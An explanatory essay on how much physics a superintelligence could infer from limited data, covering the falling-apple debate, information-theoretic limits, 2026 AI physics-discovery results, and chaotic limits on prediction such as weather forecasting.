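The best-known reply to Yudkowsky's claim is *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. titotal takes the claim to mean that the AI would rate Newtonian gravity highly after three frames of the apple, and give general relativity a decent chance after one frame of an apple and one of grass. This is stronger than what Yudkowsky wrote, as titotal partly acknowledges. But since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Einstein's equations, titotal argues that a hypothesis matters only if the frames give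 some reason to believe it.

titotal grants that the first few frames would teach the AI a great deal. If the markings near the middle of a red patch move further than those near its edge, for example, the patch is probably a solid object turning in three dimensions. But the returns diminish quickly. Once the AI knows that the apple accelerates steadily, the twenty-first frame adds almost nothing to the first twenty. More pixels don't necessarily help either, since the best camera in the world records nothing useful in a dark room with its lens cap on.

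The apple is also a poor guide to gravity. Newton's theory holds that all masses attract one another, but a video of two apples falling side by side doesn't show them moving towards each other. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each about a nanometre in ten seconds (ten times titotal's figure, which leaves out a step). A gentle breeze pushes several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured such a force in the 1790s, but he needed lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

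Many other explanations fit the frames at least as well. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on everything equally. To explain the fall by the attraction of masses, the AI has to suppose an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple. Even then, the frames don't show how the force changes with distance. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from telescopes. Mercury's orbit turns by an extra 43 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree, and starlight passing close to the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

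titotal ends with a trick. Readers had been studying a picture of an apple and a picture of grass, and both were computer graphics. The software that drew them contained neither theory of gravity.

### What the commenters said

One reader of the post defended Yudkowsky by arguing that general relativity may not need special evidence, because its equations are short for a mind that knows curved geometry well, and a force that weakens with the square of the distance fits Einstein's theory as well as Newton's. titotal replied that the theory did look natural to Einstein, but he already knew the laws of electromagnetism and had good evidence that the speed of light is constant, while an AI with three frames has neither.

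Others thought the AI should study the light rather than the fall. Shadows reveal where the lamp or the Sun is. A lens bends different colours by different amounts, and the resulting coloured fringes might show that the three numbers stored for each pixel measure the same kind of thing. From there the AI might work out the spectrum of sunlight, then the physics of hot objects, and eventually quantum theory or relativity. Working out the spectrum is the weak step, because a webcam records only how much light passes through a red, a green and a blue filter, and very different mixtures of light can give the same three numbers. The AI also doesn't know what the filters are, or that light has a frequency.

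A third group pointed out that a purely Newtonian world couldn't contain apples, since stable matter needs quantum mechanics. It may therefore take fewer bits to describe a simple universe that grows apples than to describe an apple pixel by pixel. titotal's computer-generated apple is a partial answer, because it needed no chemistry, but the artist who made it lived in a universe with chemistry. An ideal reasoner could in principle use that, but only by simulating whole universes, which no physical computer could do.

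The commenters also disagreed about how many bits it takes to describe the camera. One guessed that general relativity would fit in less than a kilobyte, and that a couple of megabytes of images would be more than enough to single it out. Another replied that a hypothesis has to produce the pixels, so it must also describe the camera, the apple and the planet, which takes far more bits than the laws do. An ideal reasoner might then prefer a more complicated law that is easier to connect to the picture, such as one about red patches moving down a screen.

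Yudkowsky and titotal could agree that when two theories give the same probabilities to everything in the frames, the frames don't change the odds between them. Three frames could rule out a vast number of rivals to both Einstein's theory and steady downward acceleration, but the fall itself gives no reason to prefer Einstein's theory. Any support for it would have to come from the light, the existence of apples, or the simplicity of the equations. titotal is right about the strong version of the claim, but Yudkowsky's wider point, that people overlook much of what their data contain, doesn't depend on the apple example.

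### Processing adds no information

Information theory sets a firm limit on what anyone can learn from a recording. Let X be a fact about the world, Y a recording that depends on it, and Z anything that someone computes from the recording alone. The data processing inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a friend tosses a coin out of sight and reports the result, but gets it wrong one time in ten. The report carries about 0.53 bits about the toss, and no analysis of it can extract more.

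If blur has made two number plates look identical in a photograph, no program can tell from the photograph which plate it shows. A program that "sharpens" the picture fills in the missing detail from what plates usually look like.

The inequality allows a reasoner to combine the recording with other knowledge, so someone who knows which cars were in the street that day may be able to identify the plate. It also doesn't limit how much a clever reasoner can find in the data that others have missed, such as the private key that an RSA public key determines. Yudkowsky accepts the limit in his story, which states that a bit reveals nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with.

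Finding a pattern in data doesn't always reveal what the data mean. A commenter in a related discussion gave the example of a megabyte of readings from a piece of machinery. Any compression program will find regularities in it, but the numbers may be temperatures or distances, and converting them into real units may require a calibration table that isn't in the file.

### Every learner needs assumptions

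A learner also has to guess about cases it hasn't seen. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem (1996) shows that no way of guessing is best in every possible world. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) explains the theorem loosely: if any rule could have generated the data, no learning method does better than another on average.

If every continuation of the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 is equally likely, a learner that expects the pattern to continue will predict the next digit correctly half the time, and so will one that expects it to break. The no-free-lunch theorem therefore rules out a mind that learns from data without assuming anything.

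The no-free-lunch theorem is a weak argument against superintelligence, because it averages over every possible world and nearly all of those worlds are noise. In our world, a few short laws explain a great deal. Solomonoff induction assumes that simple processes are more likely, and it works well wherever that is true. People make similar assumptions, partly because evolution built them in. An AI has to get suitable assumptions from its design or its training.

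### Several theories, one set of data

Several theories can fit all the available data equally well, which is called underdetermination. For example, if people who take a pill live longer, the pill may prolong life, or healthier people may be more likely to take it. More thought can reveal further theories that fit, but choosing between them on evidence takes new data.

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a simulated room with strange physics. A red ball and a blue ball collide and change colour, then collide again and change back. The balls may be swapping colours, or each may be switching between red and blue whenever it is hit. Both explanations fit those two collisions, however long anyone studies them. GPT-6-Astra, the OpenAI model exploring the room, made two red balls collide. Both stayed red rather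 than turning blue, so the balls were swapping colours.

Some ambiguities can't be resolved by any experiment. Newton's laws work equally well whether the whole universe is at rest or drifting steadily in one direction, so nothing that happens under those laws could reveal the drift. An ambiguity can also suggest a new theory. titotal's accelerating spaceship resembles the thought experiment Einstein began with, in which a person in a closed lift can't tell gravity from acceleration. A clever observer could get that idea from the falling apple, but the apple wouldn't be evidence for the theory Einstein built on it.

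Theories that fit the same data aren't all equally plausible, because some are much simpler than others. The choice between them may also make no practical difference. Someone who only wants to catch a falling apple can use any theory that predicts where it will be.

### A real AI starts with a library

A real AI would start with far more than three frames. It would have most of what people have written down, including Cavendish's measurements, centuries of observations of Mercury, and general relativity. titotal concedes that a real system would be far less constrained than the one in the post.

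*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models could recall the best published formula for each of 118 problems from active research in six disciplines, given only a description of the variables. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reproduced 44 per cent. These were specialised research formulas, and the models recalled textbook equations much more often.

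Researchers have also tested what models can discover when trained only on older texts. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it could rediscover general relativity. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report on an article in *Nature*, describes some early attempts. A model trained on texts from before 1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, an idea close to light quanta. But it mostly failed, and it often imitated the language of physics without following the reasoning. Another model, meant to know nothing after 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, probably because some of its documents carried the wrong dates. These models were small by current standards, so their failures are weak evidence about stronger ones.

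Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too few data to arrive at general relativity by generalising from observations, and that he couldn't have deduced the theory's starting assumptions from anything. He had to leap to a new explanation, which Zahavy thinks language models can't do because of how they are built. The history partly supports Yudkowsky, since it means that a good enough thinker needed few new observations. But Einstein also had Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which other people had developed from an enormous number of measurements.

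### The model that learned orbits

Kepler described how the planets move, and Newton later explained their motion with a law of gravity. Vafa and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learned to predict orbits would also learn the law behind them. They trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It learned to predict the next position almost perfectly, even for solar systems that were not in its training data.

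The researchers then trained the network a little more, to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if it had learned something like Newton's law, because the force follows directly from the masses and the distance. Its predictions were poor. A program that searched for a formula to fit them found a different law of gravity in each of five samples of solar systems, and all five were nonsense. One depended on a single mass and ignored distance. The data were good enough to recover Newton's law, because a simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities did so every time.

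Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor too. Newton's law must have appeared many times in their training data, but that doesn't help a model that doesn't recognise when the law applies.

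Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found what had gone wrong with the orbit model. The original design had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an arbitrary label, so the network had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together. Liu and colleagues fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors to the training data so that the network learned to recover from its own mistakes.

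The network then predicted orbits well, but its method depended on how many earlier positions it was given. With 100, it fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, like Kepler, while with only two it calculated forces, like Newton. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range predictions because small errors disturbed it less, so training for accuracy alone would favour Kepler's ellipses over Newton's laws. The other network learned a Newtonian model because researchers who already knew Newton's laws had shortened its memory. This built in the kind of assumption that the no-free-lunch theorem requires. The network did not output a law, so the researchers also had to know what a force looks like to find it inside the network.

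### Experiments with newer models

Large language models in 2026 can do much better than the orbit network when they can run experiments. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a set of tests in simulated worlds, includes a two-dimensional world where gravity weakens in proportion to distance instead of distance squared. Given 16 rounds of experiments, Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact law and identified it as the natural two-dimensional version of Newton's. In three dimensions a force spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of the distance, while in two it spreads around a circle, whose circumference grows only in proportion to the distance. Mathematics the model had already learned reduced the number of laws it had to consider.

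Real data are harder. Huang and colleagues also gave 14 models fixed sets of scientific measurements and asked for formulas that would predict measurements the models hadn't seen. On a scale where 50 means equalling the best published formula, the best model, GPT-6, averaged 51. Accuracy was a poor guide to whether a formula met the scientific requirements. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in accuracy, the more accurate one met more of the requirements only 54 per cent of the time, with ties counted as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula included a peak that doesn't exist.

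In a second test, the researchers added new terms to published formulas, and the models had to find these terms by choosing which simulated measurements to make. A model that found only the published part scored 50, and one that found every new term scored 100. GPT-6 averaged 72, and Claude Opus 5.5 came next with 59. Weaker models often came up with formulas as good as those of the leading models but submitted worse ones, because they were poor at identifying which of their formulas was best.

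The simulated room that Yang and colleagues built is the test most like the webcam case, because nobody tells the model what to look for. Fourteen versions of the room each had one altered physical law, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics. The researchers asked 12 models only to explore. A discovery counted only if the model described the law correctly and had run experiments that supported it. GPT-6-Astra managed this in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, and the other 11 models never did.

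Claude Opus 5 named the right law in 16.7 per cent of its attempts, but none of its reports had adequate evidence, so in those attempts it had a correct hypothesis without knowing that it was true. GPT-6-Astra nearly always had evidence for what it reported, but its account of the law was usually incomplete. In one room it correctly found that certain red balls attracted each other, but it did not find out how the force changed with distance or whether it applied to other red balls.

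When Yang and colleagues told GPT-6-Astra that the laws might be different and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6 per cent. Allowing 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because the model usually stopped after about 40. When it could build its own instruments, such as a pendulum or a weighing platform, it succeeded more than three times as often as when it could only push, throw and move the objects already in the room.

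## Could it discover new physics by thought alone?

A superintelligence could probably do a lot of theoretical physics from a computer. Working out what accepted theories imply takes no new measurements, and AI models already do some of it. Finding a better theory to explain existing measurements is harder, but Einstein did it. But when two theories differ only where nobody has measured, thought alone can't show which is true unless one contradicts itself.

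### Working out what accepted theories imply

In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills wrote down a type of theory that now describes every known force except gravity. *Yang-Mills Exists*, a 2026 post on the physics blog 4gravitons, explains that physicists use it through well-tested approximations and simulations, but that nobody had proved that the exact theory behind them makes mathematical sense. A simulation, for example, replaces space and time with a grid of points. For the theory to exist mathematically, the results must approach definite values as the grid gets finer, and the resulting theory must obey basic rules, such as never giving a negative probability.

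On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof of existence in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. According to DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, an internal model began with pure Yang–Mills theory, which contains only the particles that carry a force. It then moved on to quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that binds quarks into protons. Finally, it constructed a grand unified theory, which merges three forces into one and reproduces the Standard Model, physicists' theory of all the known elementary particles. Physicists wanted such a "completion" because one of the Standard Model's forces grows stronger at shorter distances, so the Standard Model probably can't be exact by itself.

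OpenAI described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and gave the physics proofs to five outside physicists instead of publishing them. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) say in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they held the material back to check that it was correct and credited earlier work fairly. Many mathematicians objected. theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a public statement that there was no scientific reason to wait, because by OpenAI's own account the Lean version was complete. On 3 November Douglas and colleagues replied that they were still checking whether the definitions in the Lean proof matched the standard ones.

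The Lean proof of the pure Yang–Mills result came out on 10 November with part of the material missing, as Lausson (2026) reported in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*. On 25 November the committee released everything else it had, including the informal proofs, and marked each item as unassessed.

The committee found that the theorem OpenAI first offered was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee had to write stronger tests, which the submission passed. It also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the work the construction is based on. By late November, outside experts had confirmed the result for pure Yang–Mills theory but had not yet reported on quantum chromodynamics or the completion of the Standard Model.

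The Millennium Prize problem on Yang–Mills theory requires proving both that the theory exists and that the lightest particle in the pure theory has a mass above zero. The existence proof doesn't change any predictions, because physicists were already getting good answers from their approximations.

The physicist Nathaniel Craig worked on a related gap in the Standard Model in *A gauge-invariant measure for lattice chiral fermions* (2026). The weak force treats left-handed and right-handed particles differently, which is hard to reproduce on a grid. The natural way to measure a wave's slope at a grid point is to compare the values on either side. But a wave that alternates between +1 and −1 has equal values on either side of every point, so its slope seems to be zero. The grid therefore contains a second, unwanted particle of the opposite handedness.

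Physicists found a way to remove the unwanted particle in the 1990s, but they then had to choose a quantity called a phase consistently for every possible arrangement of the force fields. For more than 25 years, nobody managed this for the full Standard Model. According to Newsroom America's *Physicist Proposes Candidate Lattice Definition of the Standard Model* (2026), Craig had a strategy but couldn't prove that it worked in every case, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the work on the detailed proof.

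Craig calls the construction one of principle rather than practice, and it leaves open what happens as the grid spacing shrinks to zero. Other physicists began working on it within weeks. *A Note On Lattice Definition of Gauge Theories With Chiral Fermions* (2026) credits Craig with finally overcoming the difficulties and describes another construction. In *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions*, Lu and Shao (2026) found that a main ingredient of the approach fails a standard condition at any fixed grid spacing. Without that condition, the usual method can't turn the grid into a quantum theory with well-behaved energies.

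*Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026), an earlier result on a smaller problem, shows how people and models divided the work. It concerns interactions between gluons, the particles that carry the strong force, in which one gluon spins one way relative to its motion and all the others spin the opposite way. The standard textbook argument gave this interaction zero probability in the simplest approximation. The usual calculation for n gluons has about n! terms, which is 720 for six gluons and over two million trillion for twenty.

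OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026) reports that the physicists worked out the cases up to six gluons by hand and got very complicated expressions. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and proposed a formula for any number of gluons. Another version of the model then reached the same formula and proved it in about 12 hours. *The facts on quantum self-dual Einstein gravity and self-dual Yang-Mills theory* (2026) explains that the textbook argument still holds for ordinary momenta. The new formula applies only when the momenta line up in a special way. That alignment requires complex momenta or two dimensions of time, so no collider will detect it directly.

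### Finding a better theory for recorded data

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's laws predicted. The pull of the other planets explained about 530 arcseconds a century, and later measurements put the unexplained remainder at 43. Le Verrier had predicted Neptune in 1846 from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so it was sensible for him to suggest that an unseen planet near the Sun was responsible. The planet was soon named Vulcan, but nobody found it.

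Einstein explained the remainder in November 1915. In general relativity, an orbit turns on each circuit by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where G is the strength of gravity, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is the orbit's average radius and e measures how far it departs from a circle. For the Sun, GM/c² is 1.48 kilometres. Mercury has an a of 57.9 million kilometres and an e of 0.206, so its orbit turns by an extra 0.1035 arcseconds each time round. Mercury completes 415 circuits a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no number in the formula that he could adjust to make it fit.

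Astronomers had therefore had the decisive measurement for over half a century but lacked the theory. Some of the delay came from mistakes. Zahavy recounts that in 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations but rejected them because they wrongly thought the equations disagreed with Newton's law where gravity is weak. Finding the error took two years, though proof-checking software might have caught it in an afternoon.

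Zahavy accepts that a language model given Einstein's starting assumptions could plausibly derive the rest of the theory, including Mercury's orbit, but does not accept that it could make the leap to those assumptions. Newton's laws predicted almost everything correctly, so a system that only looks for the shortest description of the data would add a planet like Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit rather than give up flat space.

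This is a reasonable worry about a system that learns only from prediction errors, but Einstein began with a contradiction on paper. Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, while under special relativity nothing can travel faster than light. Zahavy grants that an AI might find such a contradiction by searching the literature. It is harder to say whether the AI would also resolve it correctly. The results of 2026 are little evidence either way, since people chose the gluon problem and Craig supplied the strategy for the lattice. But if today's models can't do it, that is a practical limit on one kind of design.

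Physicists face Le Verrier's choice again. If the matter we can see supplied all the gravity, then beyond the bright part of a galaxy, a star four times as far from the centre would move half as fast, but measured speeds hardly fall at all. Either galaxies contain a lot of invisible "dark matter", which would outweigh ordinary matter about five to one across the universe, or the law of gravity is different from what we think. In 1983 Mordehai Milgrom proposed that gravity is stronger than Newton's law predicts when accelerations are extremely small. The idea fits many single galaxies very well, but clusters of galaxies still seem to need dark matter. Most physicists favour dark matter, partly because it also explains patterns in the oldest light in the universe.

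A superintelligence could test far more theories against these observations than people have, and might find one that explains all of them. It might still be unable to discover what dark matter is made of, because the observations so far show only its gravity. The candidates range in mass from particles much lighter than an electron to black holes heavier than the Sun, a span of roughly 90 powers of ten.

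Neutrinos, light particles that pass through almost everything, present a similar difficulty. The original Standard Model gave them no mass, but by 1998 experimenters had strong evidence that they change type as they travel, which requires at least some of them to have mass. The masses affect these changes only through the differences between their squares. The largest difference means the heaviest neutrino has at least about a ten-millionth of an electron's mass. Adding the same amount to all the squares would leave every difference unchanged, so no analysis of the changes in type can recover the masses themselves.

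Physicists also don't know whether a neutrino is the same particle as its antiparticle. Both possibilities fit all the data so far. If the two are the same, some atomic nuclei should very occasionally emit two electrons and no neutrinos. Experimenters look for this by monitoring large amounts of purified material deep underground for years.

### Choosing between theories where nobody has measured

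The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) collides protons at an energy of 13.6 trillion electronvolts. Physicists expect quantum effects to become important in gravity at around the Planck energy, √(ħc⁵/G), or 1.2 × 10²⁸ electronvolts, which is about 10¹⁵ times higher. Reaching it with the LHC's magnets would require a ring about 2,500 light years around. Two theories of quantum gravity could make the same predictions for every experiment anyone can do and completely different ones at that energy.

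Theories can sometimes be tested indirectly. Many grand unified theories predict that protons occasionally decay, even though the particles responsible are far too heavy for any collider to make. The simplest such theory, from 1974, predicted an average proton lifetime of at most around 10³¹ years. About 3,000 tonnes of water contain 10³³ protons, so about a hundred of them should decay each year. Physicists watched tanks of roughly that size in the 1980s and saw no decays. It took an experiment to show that this elegant theory was wrong. OpenAI's completion of the Standard Model also needs an experimental test, because a proof that a theory is consistent doesn't show that nature follows it.

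Even a correct prediction can take decades to confirm. Peter Higgs and others proposed the mechanism behind the Higgs boson in 1964, and the LHC's experimenters announced the particle in 2012. Better thinking could have shortened part of that delay, since theorists took until 1971 to prove that theories of this type give finite answers. But the theory didn't fix the particle's mass, so experimenters had to search a wide range, and 14 years passed between the LHC's approval and its first beam.

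### How far theory can run ahead of experiment

Yudkowsky's essay *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) defends confidence in a theory before the crucial test. When asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, Einstein replied that he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Yudkowsky argues that this was less arrogant than it sounds. Picking one theory out of 100 million equally likely candidates takes about 27 bits of evidence, since 2²⁷ is about 134 million. By the time Einstein had enough evidence to single out general relativity as worth considering, he had most of the evidence he needed to believe it.

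Mathematical consistency can do much to narrow down the possible theories. In the Standard Model, the electric charges in each family of particles must add up to zero, counting each quark three times because it comes in three varieties. An up quark has a charge of 2/3, a down quark −1/3, an electron −1 and a neutrino 0, so the total is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. When physicists found the bottom quark in 1977, the charges in its family added up to −2. They concluded that it must have a partner with a charge of 2/3, and experimenters found that partner, the top quark, in 1995. Consistency didn't determine the top quark's mass, which turned out to be far higher than many had expected.

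Yudkowsky's argument is weaker as an account of how confident a theorist should feel. People can think of a theory for bad reasons as well as good ones. Einstein also believed in the faulty theory of 1913, and in 1914 he tried to prove that it was the only one possible. It predicted just 18 of Mercury's 43 missing arcseconds. That failure helped turn Einstein against it, so even the most famous success of pure thought relied on a measurement to expose a mistake. Einstein then spent about three decades looking for a theory to unite gravity with electromagnetism, and never found one that worked.

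Supersymmetry is a more recent cautionary example. It predicts a heavier partner for every known particle, which would neatly explain why the Higgs boson is so light, and many theorists expected the LHC to find some of these partners. Experiments there have found none and have ruled out many of the simplest versions of the theory. Supersymmetry remains possible because the partners may be too heavy for the LHC to produce.

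Some of the best theorists have worked for half a century on string theory, which treats particles as tiny vibrating strings. It includes gravity and has produced important mathematics, but no experiment has confirmed anything that only string theory predicts. A common estimate is that it allows around 10⁵⁰⁰ different universes, each with its own particles and forces. Identifying one of them takes about 1,660 bits of relevant information, and physicists may not have that much.

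A superintelligence might do much better if only one consistent theory contains both gravity and the particles we know. It could then find that theory by mathematics and would hardly need new experiments. Nobody knows whether there is only one. OpenAI's results are mildly discouraging because they concern several different theories that are all consistent. However, none of these theories includes gravity, and requiring a theory to include it could rule out many possibilities.

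### Would new laws bring new powers?

The physicist Sean Carroll argues that people already know the laws that govern everyday matter. These are the Standard Model and general relativity for weak gravity, which Carroll together calls the Core Theory. This theory is incomplete, since it leaves out dark matter and fails inside black holes. Carroll claims only that whatever is missing makes no noticeable difference to tables, brains or computers.

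The argument relies on a feature of quantum field theory, the framework behind the Standard Model. Suppose an unknown particle could push on the electrons in your body. The equations that describe this push also imply that collisions between an electron and its antiparticle would sometimes create the unknown particle. Physicists have collided huge numbers of electrons and protons and have found every particle that could noticeably affect ordinary matter. Any particle still undiscovered must be too heavy to make, too short-lived to have an effect, or too weak in its interactions. A new long-range force would show up in laboratory experiments unless it were much weaker than gravity.

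If Carroll is right, discovering the ultimate laws of physics would not enable an AI to move objects by thought or send signals faster than light. The argument assumes that quantum field theory holds in everyday conditions, but very many precise experiments support that assumption.

The best objection is that technology can create conditions that don't occur in everyday life. In the early 1980s, Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan worked out that a magnetic monopole of the kind many grand unified theories predict could repeatedly make protons decay as it passed through matter. A device built around such a monopole could turn ordinary matter into energy, and one gram contains about as much as the Nagasaki bomb released. Carroll's argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns matter with no monopoles in it. An AI could work out the theory on a computer, but the device would still need a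 monopole. Making one would take roughly a trillion times the LHC's energy, and people have searched for natural ones for decades without success.

New capabilities are more likely to come from known physical laws than from undiscovered ones. In 1929 Paul Dirac wrote that physicists already knew the laws behind all of chemistry and that the difficulty was solving the equations. In 1986 two experimenters discovered ceramics that conduct electricity without resistance at temperatures most theorists had thought too high. Nobody had predicted these ceramics, although they required no new fundamental law. How many such discoveries an AI could make without a laboratory depends on how well calculation can replace experiments.

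## How far ahead could it predict?

Knowing the laws of everyday matter isn't always enough to predict what will happen next. A superintelligence could predict eclipses for centuries to come, but it almost certainly couldn't predict in autumn whether it will rain in London on a particular day the following spring. Nobody knows how far ahead it could predict human affairs. In 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly matched the best human ones on questions about the next few months.

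### How errors grow

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀e^(λt)

Here δ₀ is the error at the start, δ(t) is the error after time t, and λ is the rate of growth. If Δ is the largest error you can tolerate, the forecast is useful for a time

T = ln(Δ/δ₀) / λ

If errors double every day, forecasting ten days ahead requires a starting error about 1,000 times smaller than the one you can tolerate at the end. Each additional ten days requires another factor of 1,000, so a thirty-day forecast needs a starting error about a billion times smaller. As Heninger and Johnson point out, this means the length of the forecast grows only logarithmically with the precision of the measurements. Once a forecaster has the right equations and enough computing power, further reasoning can't make up for imprecise measurements.

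Errors grow at very different rates in different systems. The planets' orbits are chaotic too, but an error in them takes about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, which is why eclipses are easy to predict.

### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Heninger (2023) worked out the limit for a simplified game of pinball. A ball bounces without friction between three round discs of radius R = 2 centimetres, separated by gaps of L = 5 centimetres. The player tries to keep the ball among the discs for as long as possible.

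Suppose the ball arrives a small distance d to one side of its intended path. It hits a slightly different part of the curved edge, where the surface is tilted by an extra angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles that angle, so by the time the ball has crossed the gap to the next disc, it is off course by at least

2L/R × d = 5d

The error therefore grows at least fivefold with each bounce. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres after twelve bounces, since 5¹² is about 244 million. By then, a ball that should hit the middle of a disc could miss it completely.

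| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| A tenth of a millimetre | 3 |
| A thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| A hundred-thousandth of a millimetre | 9 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |

Heninger argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out any finer aim than this, because the more precisely you fix an object's position, the less certain its velocity becomes. That limit is too strict for something as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre a second, the principle alone would allow an aim more than ten million times finer than an atom's width. In practice, the jiggling of the atoms in the ball and the discs would limit the aim first. But even that finer aim would add only about ten bounces, so Heninger's conclusion holds with a somewhat higher number.

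### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known limit of this kind applies to weather forecasts. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 study by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. Scientists estimated from this that detailed forecasts could never reach much beyond two weeks.

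In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a reason to think the limit is stricter than ordinary chaos implies. Errors in small, fast motions such as gusts grow much faster than errors in large weather systems, and they spread into those systems. Each reduction in error therefore gains less time than the last, because the errors that remain are smaller and grow faster. In an invented example, halving the errors might gain three days the first time, a day and a half the second time and 18 hours the third. If that pattern continued, the total gain would stay below six days however many times the errors were halved. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect, though many people use the name for chaos in general.

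More recent estimates are slightly longer. Vonich and Hakim cite one study in which cutting today's measurement errors tenfold would extend useful forecasts outside the tropics to about 15 days. They also cite simulations in which errors level off after about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these figures come from models of the atmosphere, and nobody has proved them, so the two-week limit is a conjecture.

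### What AI weather models have achieved

AI has already overturned one pessimistic estimate of how much data weather forecasting needs. The estimate, described in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), was that forecasting from past records alone would take about 10³⁰ years of data. AI models trained on about 40 years of data now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, using far less computing power. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today. Neural networks instead learn general rules, and can apply what they learned from a storm in one region to a storm in another.

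Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) reports that its model can give an extra day's warning of a cyclone. That could save many lives, but it doesn't come close to testing the two-week limit.

Progress is much slower at longer range. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), models built for ordinary forecasts are often less accurate after about ten days than the historical averages for the time of year. In autumn 2025, a system called MicroDuet won an international contest for forecasts three and four weeks ahead, beating six government agencies and 34 other teams. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026) gives MicroDuet's skill at forecasting rain and snow as 0.06 to 0.07, on a scale where the historical averages score 0 and a perfect forecast scores 1; all six agencies scored below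 0.

Physics-based models are still competitive for forecasts several weeks ahead. On 4 December 2026, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts announced experimental AI forecasts up to six weeks ahead, in ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026). A research paper on the same system, also called *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), compared several models' forecasts from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026 and found that the centre's physics-based model predicted temperature best at three and four weeks ahead.

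### Can AI models test the limit?

Vonich and Hakim think the atmosphere may be predictable for a month. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at 732 moments in 2020 and ran GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, from each. They compared each forecast with the real weather, calculated which small changes to the starting state would have reduced the error, made those changes and reran the forecast, repeating the process many times. The final changes were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere, and they cut the forecast error at ten days by an average of 86 per cent. In 61 cases the researchers adjusted the starting state to fit a longer period of 32 days, and those forecasts were useful for 27.5 days.

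Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this method works only when the later weather is already known. Each starting state contains roughly ten million adjustable numbers, so some of the changes may have steered GraphCast towards the known answer instead of correcting the measurements. When the researchers put the same starting states into another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast. Much of the improvement therefore came from compensating for GraphCast's faults. Vonich and Hakim reply that the forecasts matched the real atmosphere, and that the simplest explanation is that its large-scale patterns are predictable for that long.

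A second objection is that AI models may not reproduce how errors really grow. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) tested four recent models and found that they reproduce the spread of errors to larger scales but not the rapid early growth of very small errors. A model in which small errors grow too slowly will make the weather look more predictable than it is.

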